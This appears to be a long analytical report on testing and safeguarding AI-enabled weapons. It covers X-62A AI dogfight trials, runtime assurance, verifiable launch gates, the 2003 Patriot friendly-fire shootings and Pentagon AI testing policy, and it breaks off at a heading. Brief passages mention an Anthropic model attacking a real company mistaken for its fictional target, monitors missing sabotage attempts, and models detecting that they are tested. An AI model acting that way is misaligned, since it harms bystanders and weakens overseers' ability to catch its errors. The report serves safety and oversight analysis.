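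The aircraft made 21 test flights by September 2023. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes three separate test windows. That September, the agents flew against a crewed F-16. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that they began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, which leaves a person almost no time to react.

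Two safety pilots were aboard and could disengage the AI independently. They never had to during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said whether the AI or the human pilot won.

Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes engineers updating the software overnight and flying it the next morning. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited this speed to the aircraft's "safety trip" system, which lets the team fly new agents within hours without safety or airworthiness problems. The system's role in allowing such fast updates is probably the most useful lesson of the trials for other weapons programs.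 Conventional certification of each version would have taken far longer than a night.

The trials measure reliability poorly. Even if the safety pilots had not intervened in any of the 21 flights, the 95% upper bound on the rate of interventions would be about 13% per flight. A lack of interventions also wouldn't show how well the automatic safeguards work, because an agent that rarely approaches a limit rarely tests them.

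The conditions were also much easier than war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A does not combine its AI with real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a related plan to test a neural network under runtime assurance. The plan specified daylight flights with no adversary, each planned and simulated beforehand.

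A later experiment tested the limits more directly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed a runtime assurance program on the X-62A in September 2024 and had a human pilot try to break its limits. Their program blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the last point from which the backup can still keep the aircraft safe. The backup is a level turn of up to 180 degrees, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the program prevented both.

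The software passed all 14 tests over five flights, which by itself gives a 95% upper bound of about 19% on its failure rate per test. The stronger evidence is a proof that an aircraft following the mathematical model will always stay within the limits. That model treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. The real jet briefly exceeded its g limit by a fraction of a g because it responds to commands with a slight delay. Engineers can allow for such errors by setting the software's limit slightly inside the real one.

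These flights had a human at the controls. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier simulated a neural network flying the X-62A, and in that simulation the safety program also took evasive action when another aircraft got in the way.

### From flying to firing

The Air Force plans to buy more than 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In December 2025, Boeing announced that its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a similar drone, had destroyed a target drone over Australia with an air-to-air missile. The Ghost Bat fired after receiving authorisation from an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft.

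Under an authorisation like this, the drone's software can find a target, track it and move into position, but it cannot fire the missile until someone approves the shot. If that person also selects the target, Directive 3000.09 would treat the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon and exempt it from senior review.

Simple code can confirm that an authorisation is genuine, recent and for the right radar track but, like the coded launcher lock described earlier, it cannot stop a launch that someone approves on an agent's mistaken advice. Runtime assurance for flight doesn't help with this, since an aircraft can fire at friendly forces while staying within its altitude limits.

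### Why engineers can verify these monitors

Hobbs and colleagues ask how the monitor itself can be checked. One answer is to keep it simple. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, so engineers can study it thoroughly in advance.

The limits are also physical quantities. "Stay above 18,700 feet" has one meaning, and instruments can measure whether the aircraft is above that height. The backup leaves the aircraft in a safe state, whatever the main controller was doing. A jet in level flight at a safe height can stay there for some time while someone works out what went wrong.

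Auto GCAS still depends on its inputs. If the navigation system reported that an upright jet was upside down, Auto GCAS could roll the jet over and pull it into the ground. Separate checks therefore look for missing signals and implausible readings, and block the automatic recovery if the data look wrong.

### A gate for the air-defence fleet

The air-defence fleet could have a similar program between the agent and the launcher. It would let through only launch orders that meet fixed conditions, roughly as strong links in a nuclear weapon do with electrical energy.

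| Limit | What the gate's code checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The interception will take place inside the defended zone and outside airliner corridors | Whether an aircraft inside the zone is friendly |
| Target list | An officer has approved this radar track | Whether the officer approved the right track |
| Weapon count | The fleet has launched fewer than 20 interceptors in the past hour | Whether those launches were justified |
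| Time window | The approval is less than a minute old | Whether the situation has changed since |

The gate has to take the target's position from the radar, not from the agent's order. Otherwise an agent that was confused or had its own aim could get a forbidden launch approved by putting permitted coordinates in the order.

A cap on launches limits the damage from common-cause failures. If a faulty update made all the assistants fire at friendly aircraft on the same afternoon, they could launch only 20 interceptors an hour. But a real massed attack might require more than 20 in five minutes, so commanders would have to raise the cap in wartime, when mistakes are also most likely.

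Suppose the gate stops 90% of the bad launches that the agent attempts, and an AI monitor then misses 10% of the rest. With one attempt per 10,000 actions, the rate of unmonitored catastrophic actions is

0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in a million

To achieve the same rate without the gate, the AI monitor could miss no more than 1% of attempts. Showing that it misses no more than 10% takes about 30 red-team attempts, all stopped, while showing no more than 1% takes 300. The 30 attempts would have to be ones that had already passed the gate, which are likely to be the hardest to recognise.

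The gate's 90% stop rate depends on the mix of attempts. It would stop nearly all launches in the wrong direction or at the wrong time, but an enemy who knew the rules would try to trick the agent into firing at a friendly jet inside the zone. The gate would stop none of those attempts, even if its code had no bugs.

### Proving the gate's code

Perfect code is a more realistic aim than it used to be. In formal verification, engineers state a rule mathematically, such as "the gate never sends a firing signal unless the interception point is inside the zone", and then prove that the code obeys it for every possible input. A launch order of five 32-bit numbers has about 10⁴⁸ possible values, too many to test. A proof covers them all, so the rule of three does not apply.

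Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language account, *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and are typically 600,000 lines each. Nobody has to read them, because a separate program called Rocq checks that they are valid.

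Claude worked on compiled machine code, the instructions a processor runs, so a faulty compiler could not add an error after the proof. It also found bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory.

A launch gate could be smaller than many of these libraries, and the cost of proving its code should keep falling. But the libraries' proofs show that particular parts will not crash under stated conditions, while a proof for a gate would have to show that the gate makes the right decision. The existing proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor and in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. A fire-control computer that handles several radars at once would need a more complicated proof.

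Engineers must also write the rule correctly, because a valid proof shows only that the gate follows the rule. Suppose they prove that the gate allows a launch only if the target is inside the zone when the order arrives. A jet flying at 250 metres a second travels 7.5 kilometres during an interceptor's 30-second flight, so the interception could still happen over an airliner corridor, with disastrous results.

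An Anthropic experiment suggests that finding bugs through proofs depends heavily on knowing the rule the code should follow. Researchers asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs in a set of programs by attempting informal proofs that the code was correct. It found 8 when it had to work out the intended rule itself and all 21 when the researchers supplied it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification company in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the main constraint. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but notes that verified systems can still have bugs.

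A proof may also describe something slightly different from the program in use. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype for proving which AI model produced a given answer, exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code. Its developers do not promise that the three match, so people have to compare them by hand, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains.

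The proof also doesn't cover the radar's accuracy. If the radar put one target in 100,000 in the wrong place, the gate could allow a forbidden launch at some of those targets while still following its rule. The same could happen if the map were missing an airliner corridor. Hardware can fail too, since a relay stuck closed could fire an interceptor regardless of the code's output.

### Whether the target is hostile

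The air-defence agent's most dangerous mistake is to classify a friendly aircraft as an enemy, and no instrument measures hostility. Radar gives speed, height and direction, and a transponder may give an identity, but these are only clues, since a friendly jet can have a broken transponder and an enemy can send a false signal.

Engineers could turn some of the clues into fixed rules. For example, a gate that blocked shots at anything slower than 300 metres a second would protect nearly every airliner. But it would also block shots at most drones and many cruise missiles, which fly at about the same speed as airliners or slower. A more selective rule would have to weigh several uncertain clues. The military wanted an AI model to do that weighing, and testers can only estimate how often such a model gets it wrong.

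The backup is also less safe than an aircraft's, because holding fire can lead to deaths too. Passing the decision to an officer is a safe backup only if the officer has the time and information to make it. A gate that can only block orders can't correct an agent that fails to fire when it should.

Sometimes people can settle the question in advance and give the gate a list to check against. When Anthropic's model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, a gate with a list of permitted network addresses would have stopped the attack. The code would only have had to check each address against the list, because the person who wrote the list would have known which company was real.

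An air-defence gate could use lists in the same way, for instance by refusing to fire at aircraft that are following a filed flight plan. Officers could check the coordinates of a fixed target, such as a bridge, days before a strike, but they cannot list in advance an unidentified aircraft that appears on radar two minutes before it reaches the base.

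## The Patriot missile's friendly-fire shootings of 2003

Patriot crews had to make judgments like this during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Since the 1980s, its computers have been able to choose a target and fire unless an operator stops them. In eleven days, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The military had seen the same kind of mistake in tests and exercises since the early 1990s.

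### The three incidents

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the board of inquiry findings summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The system sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

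A day or two later, a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and disabled it with a radar-seeking missile, injuring nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the Patriot operating automatically while they took cover.

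On 2 April, near Karbala, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named American Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last email home.

### How Patriot classified the aircraft

Patriot cannot fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to control each step.

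The Patriot's computer classified a track by its flight path and other characteristics, and treated a missing identification reply as one sign of a hostile missile. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

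Patriot could shoot down an aircraft without classifying it as a missile. When Patriot radars operated close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" of nonexistent ballistic missiles, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. After the Tornado shooting, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before firing. In Hawley's account, a false track appeared on 2 April and a battalion officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found White's F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it.

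Accounts differ on how long the operators had to decide whether to fire. The British board said the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put the decision time at less than ten seconds. They may have timed different stages of the engagement. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system.

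### Why the safeguards failed together

Coalition aircraft carried transponders that answered coded radio requests, a system called identification friend or foe. Its codes included Mode 4, which was encrypted, and Mode 1, which was not. The Tornado was supposed to have at least five protections.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Mode 4 reply | The transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power |
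| Mode 1 reply | The battery had not loaded the codes, and a transponder without power might not have answered anyway |
| Classification by computer | The criteria were too broad, and the missing reply helped the Tornado meet them |
| Procedures for aircraft with a failed transponder | The aircrew did not know that theirs had failed |
| The Patriot crew's judgment | The screen showed a missile, and the crew had no direct link to its battalion |

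The transponder fault alone defeated or weakened most of these. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace and may also have had more trouble getting the Mode 1 codes. An engineer who multiplied five failure probabilities as if they were independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of all five failures happening together.

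The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly across the war, and that batteries, ships and radar aircraft shared much less information than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, too many identification requests had overloaded aircraft transponders in earlier tests and exercises. Adding batteries could therefore make identification worse.

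### What tests had shown before the war

A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high 'fratricide' levels" (killing of one's own side) in Patriot tests in the early 1990s, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*. The military also confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot with simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s flying together if the missiles had been real. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* dates the 2002 exercise to April, less than a year before the invasion.

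Operational tests had also shown that Patriot's computer misclassified tracks. Hawley found that developers did not fully correct this problem in later software and that operators' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators, as human monitors, would make up for the computer's errors, but it never tested whether they could or measured how often they missed one.

Testers had therefore found the kind of error that killed the Tornado's crew without needing millions of trials, but the Army went to war without an adequate fix. Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon's operational testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that hitting targets had taken priority over avoiding friendly fire.

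The ghost tracks are a better example of a gap between test conditions and war. Coalition forces deployed about 60 Patriot batteries amid 41,000 friendly flights, conditions that a test range could hardly reproduce. A test with one battery would not reveal an error caused by several radars close together. MIT Technology Review reports that the Defense Science Board thought flawed intelligence had led the coalition to deploy too many Patriots. The Army had also trained operators for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, and no Iraqi aircraft flew.

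### Four failure rates from one war

US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That is a failure rate of 18%, but the rate is very different if the two shootings are divided by something other than engagements. The last column uses the example scale in the appendix to Military Standard 882E.

| Denominator | Number | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper bound | Level for the estimate |
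|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 11 | 18% | 47% | Frequent |
| Day of war | 30 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 5 | Probable |
| Friendly flight | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 6,500 | Remote |
| Possible sighting of a friendly aircraft by a battery | 2.5 million | 0.8 in a million | 2.6 in a million | Improbable |

The sightings figure is 41,000 flights times 60 batteries, which assumes that every battery could have seen every flight once. This estimate is crude, but it is consistent with the Defense Science Board's statement that possible sightings were "in the millions". The board added that with so many possible sightings, even very unlikely failures could cause friendly-fire deaths.

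The upper bounds assume that the shootings were independent, which is doubtful because they had some causes in common and the standby order after the first shooting contributed to the second. CBS News also counts the F-16 incident, which makes three of 12 engagements, or 25%, although the Patriot involved never fired.

A contractor could describe this record as less than one error per million sightings, a risk that a program manager could accept without anyone else's approval. A pilot who flew 30 missions would have faced a risk of about one in 700. The 18% figure is the most relevant one for an officer deciding whether to trust a launch recommendation.

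But that figure depends on how many enemy missiles there are. If Patriots had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles, at the same error rate per friendly flight, only two of 902 engagements would have been mistakes, or 0.2%. A system that performs well in the heavy attack it was built for can therefore be dangerous in a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, even if its classifier is just as accurate.

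### Vigilance and automation bias

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley argues that people are very poor at monitoring a system that is nearly always right. Operators check it less and less, lose track of the wider situation, and are then slow to take over. As a result, they tend to accept the machine's output without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias, so a crew can be present at every launch without stopping any of the mistaken ones.

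The Army's training and culture made automation bias more likely. Hawley quotes a motto of sorts from the official inquiries: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews practised fixed drills and rarely had to work out whether the computer was wrong. They had also focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and according to the Army briefing, some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

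Hawley had warned about relying on automation in air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 war, a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley has a personal stake in this account, but the Army's inquiry also criticised the drills, and the Defense Science Board found that operators had learned to trust the software.

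### The Army's reply

The military defended Patriot mainly on its record against missiles. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of the nine engagements had succeeded and the ninth probably had, and called the missile defence "a substantial success". None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. A fair assessment of Patriot should include the lives those interceptions may have saved, although the missiles were easier targets than the Scuds Iraq fired in 1991 because they were slower and didn't break up in flight.

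US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed its procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the investigation of White's death put more blame on Patriot operators. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order to ready the launchers, because the officer could have stopped the engagement after launch.

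Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was judging with hindsight. The officer made a mistake, but it was an easy one to make in a system where an order to get ready can fire a missile. *Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had very little time and information.

### The fixes and later tests

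After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriots launched no more missiles in that campaign, but they also had no more ballistic missiles to stop, so there was no test of whether approval would come in time. Hawley thinks it often would not. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

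The Army also added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes it as a step back from full automation. With this setting on, readying a launcher would not have been enough to fire at White's jet, but the false track would still have been on the screen. Trainers began to include incidents like those of 2003 in their exercises and to teach crews how to question the computer's classifications. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the transponder could fail.

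A 2006 test of software meant to correct many of the wartime problems still produced frequent friendly-fire incidents, and Hawley says that the request to release the software mostly ignored the operators' difficulties. By 2011, the Pentagon's test director had found that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no rates, so we can't tell whether they had become less common.

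Systems other than the Patriot have also been involved in friendly fire. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that in December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in an apparent case of friendly fire, and that both aviators ejected safely.

### A veto and an independent check

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's actions, but Hawley considers reliable human supervision of such a complex system "an unreasonable performance expectation". Both can be right if operators get better information along with more control. The British board thought that if the Patriot crew had seen the wider air picture, it would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. The Tornado's crew might then have survived.

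A person who has seconds to veto a launch and sees only the system's own display adds less protection than an independent check. Suppose the hypothetical air-defence agent orders a launch at a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 actions, and an officer who sees only the agent's display stops half of those launches. The fleet would still shoot at about 180 friendly aircraft in ten years. If a controller with a separate radar feed and a list of friendly flights missed 1% of the bad orders, the total would be three or four. The directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons treats both arrangements the same, as long as the person can intervene in time.

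An agent built on a language model could make the officer's job harder by giving a fluent explanation for its mistake. The explanation would come from the same radar data as the launch order, so it would add no new evidence, though an officer with ten seconds to decide might feel that it did.

Even if automatic fire were reserved for ballistic missiles, the system would still need an independent check, because the false track that led to White's death looked like one. The battalion needed data from a sensor not affected by the same interference, which could have shown that no missile was there.

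## How the Pentagon tests military AI in 2026, and the dispute over acceptable risk

Before the 2003 Iraq war, the Army never tested whether Patriot operators could catch the computer's mistakes. The Pentagon's current manual for testing military AI requires that kind of test, but it doesn't cover generative AI, including the language models that most AI agents run on. The office that oversees the tests has also lost most of its civilian posts since May 2025. Officials, AI companies and humanitarian organisations disagree about how much risk to accept, and so about what the tests would have to show.

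### Who tests, and by what rules

Developmental testers work alongside engineers and check whether a system meets its specifications. Operational testers, who belong to separate agencies in the military services, then try the system under realistic conditions. Congress created the office of the director of operational test and evaluation in 1983 to oversee operational testing. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) describes the scandals that led to the office's creation, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an air-defence gun that failed its tests. The director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress.

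Manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The main text on developmental testing of AI is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, a small change in the input can change the result, and developers alter them quickly. Testers therefore have trouble generalising from particular tests, which they must do to put a 95% upper confidence bound on a failure rate.

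The guidebook recommends involving testers early, writing requirements they can check, and using formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof that could verify a launch gate. It leaves the problems of testing generative AI to later editions.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024) sets out the rules for operational testing. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as radar tracks marked friendly or hostile. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department planned to add both once test procedures matured. As issued, the manual covers a conventional radar classifier but not an air-defence assistant built on a language model. Directive 3000.09's testing rules would still apply if the assistant counted as part of a weapon system. Testers could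 also use the manual's methods, but it would not require them to.

Even for the systems it covers, the manual sets no confidence level and no maximum failure rate.

| Subject | What the manual requires | What it leaves to each program |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "Scientific rigor" and robust statistical analysis | The confidence level and the tolerance |
| Rare failures | Simulation to help test infrequent and dangerous conditions | How rare a condition the tests must reach |
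| Enemy action | Tests with poisoned data, deceptive inputs and attempts to extract information from the model | How skilled the attackers are and how long they get |
| Human supervision | An evaluation of whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react to it | How often users may fail |
| After fielding | A monitoring plan and criteria that trigger new tests | How large a change triggers them |

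The manual's requirement on human supervision is the one Patriot most needed. Testers who followed it properly would get an estimate of the operators' miss rate, even if they called it something else.

Programs must also report measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. For a monitor, recall is the share of attempted catastrophic actions that it flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Accuracy is the share of all its classifications that are correct, which can be very misleading when failures are rare. If one in 10,000 of the air-defence fleet's actions is an attempted catastrophic action, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. A far safer monitor that catches 99% of attempts and flags 1% of harmless actions is only 99% accurate.

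One of the manual's better rules requires testers to keep a set of cases that the developers never see, including some unlike the training data. This stops developers from tuning a model to the test, but the model could still detect that it is being tested.

### The cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut staff and drop any work not required by law. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he wrote that a review had found redundant functions that slowed delivery of the best systems to troops, and he estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. The order reduced the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30.

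The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told GAO they had been given more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Some posts have since been restored, and GAO counted 45 in January 2026. The cybersecurity assessment team, which the order had cut from ten posts to five, was back to nine.

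The office oversaw 173 programs in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024. Some left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

A weapons-connected agent might never get onto the list. Many new systems now go through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route that skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programs in February 2026. The office's staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational tests. An AI air-defence program could well take this route innocently, because commanders under drone attack want help soon.

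By the end of July 2026, the office had also taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website, and people now need a Defense Department access card to read them. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is reasonable, because AI models make it easy to combine scattered facts. But Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, argue in their letter that the law requires an unclassified version and that the reports help get dangerous faults fixed.

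With fewer experts, the office is also less likely to notice when a program's evidence is weak, for example when 1,000 red-team attempts are variations on ten ideas.

### Ten AI projects under audit

In October 2026, GAO reported on whether the department was carrying out its policy on "Responsible AI", the department's term for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the policy from ethical principles in 2020 to a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

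The auditors asked ten parts of the department, including all the Pentagon's military services, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not. The four may be more worrying, because any system that helps identify targets carries some risk, and an office that has found none may not have looked hard. Some of the projects, however, were at an early stage.

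Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the policy's main tenets. But nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to do so. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a report KJZZ carried that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions.

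In one written answer, an Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), from the news blog Bot Mutiny. Under the test manual, testers should seek contracts that give them access to training data and model parameters. If a company refuses, they can still count failures, but they cannot use most of the methods that estimate rare failures from inside a model. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the work on targeting presumably takes place.

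The Responsible AI Division, the central office for this policy, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials said it was unlikely to fill the others while the organisation above it restructured. A council meant to share solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April 2026. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staffing problem. The department agreed to both but had carried out neither by 22 October.

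The survey supports only modest conclusions. GAO warns that the ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and they were not chosen at random. Even if they had been, three "don't know" answers out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for all projects. Respondents also answered between June and August 2025, before the department told everyone to move faster in its new AI strategy. The staffing figures don't have the sampling problem because they are counts of actual posts.

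### The cost of delay

That strategy, issued in January 2026, puts the department on a "wartime footing" and sets new timelines for AI development. According to GAO, the strategy also directs officials to measure new AI by its effect on the mission. In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the risks to national security of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

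His September 2026 memorandum applies the same reasoning to counter-drone systems. It treats delay as a risk alongside the risk of an accident, and it allows interim approvals so that troops can use a system before the full process is over. Troops face a real danger from drones, one of which killed three American soldiers in January 2024 at Tower 22, a base in Jordan.

Some outside experts also want lighter rules for the tests themselves. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that test safety policies should reflect the different risk to life when a system has no crew. This makes sense for a drone that may crash on an empty range, but it would not justify lighter rules for the fleet's launch decisions, because the people most at risk are in other aircraft.

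To put numbers on the argument from delay, suppose the air-defence assistants would save two lives a month, so a year's delay would lead to 24 deaths. Suppose also that each unintended strike hits a friendly jet and kills its crew of two. The assistants then save more lives than they take if they cause fewer than 12 such strikes a year, or about one in 30,000 actions. By the rule of three, testers could support a rate below that with about 90,000 failure-free actions, which the fleet takes in three months. Three months of trials with the launch tools disabled would lead to six deaths through delay, which is a good reason not to spend eight years trying to show a failure rate below one in a million.

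The answer is very different if the likely mistake is shooting down an airliner with 300 people aboard. The assistants would then do more harm than good if they shot one down more than once every 12.5 years, or about once in 4.6 million actions. To test for that, the fleet would have to run for 37 years without a failure. A commander who wanted the assistants sooner could instead use a launch gate, with code that engineers can verify, to stop them from firing into airliner corridors.

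The harm from delay supports a looser tolerance for some errors, but someone still has to estimate the failure rate. Hegseth's comparison between slowness and imperfect alignment is a claim about which risk is larger, and for a particular weapon that depends on the failure rate. An interim approval could help produce that estimate if it limited where the weapon operated, ended on a fixed date and required the crews to record every near miss.

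### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026, Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, refused to remove two limits from its terms of use, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that supplying the models for that use would endanger American troops and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

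The department replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. But it wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes and would not let a company decide how it ran its operations. The January strategy had already taken this position. According to GAO, Responsible AI now means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

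The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 13 October 2026, the company asked all the judges of the federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, according to Bot Mutiny. The Pentagon declined to comment on the litigation.

The two sides mainly disagreed about who should decide. The department can fairly say that elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters for the use of force. Its commanders also know far more than Anthropic about the conditions in which a weapon would operate. But Anthropic knows more about how its models fail. Its published results are consistent with Amodei's claim, since its monitor missed some sabotage attempts even in tests with no jammed radar or enemy.

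Neither side has published a failure rate for a frontier model in a weapon, or said what rate would resolve the dispute. The department's case would be stronger if it could independently check the supplier's judgment. Its manual for operational tests does not currently cover generative AI, so a program that overrides a supplier's warning has no established procedure for finding out whether the supplier was right.

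### The case for prohibition

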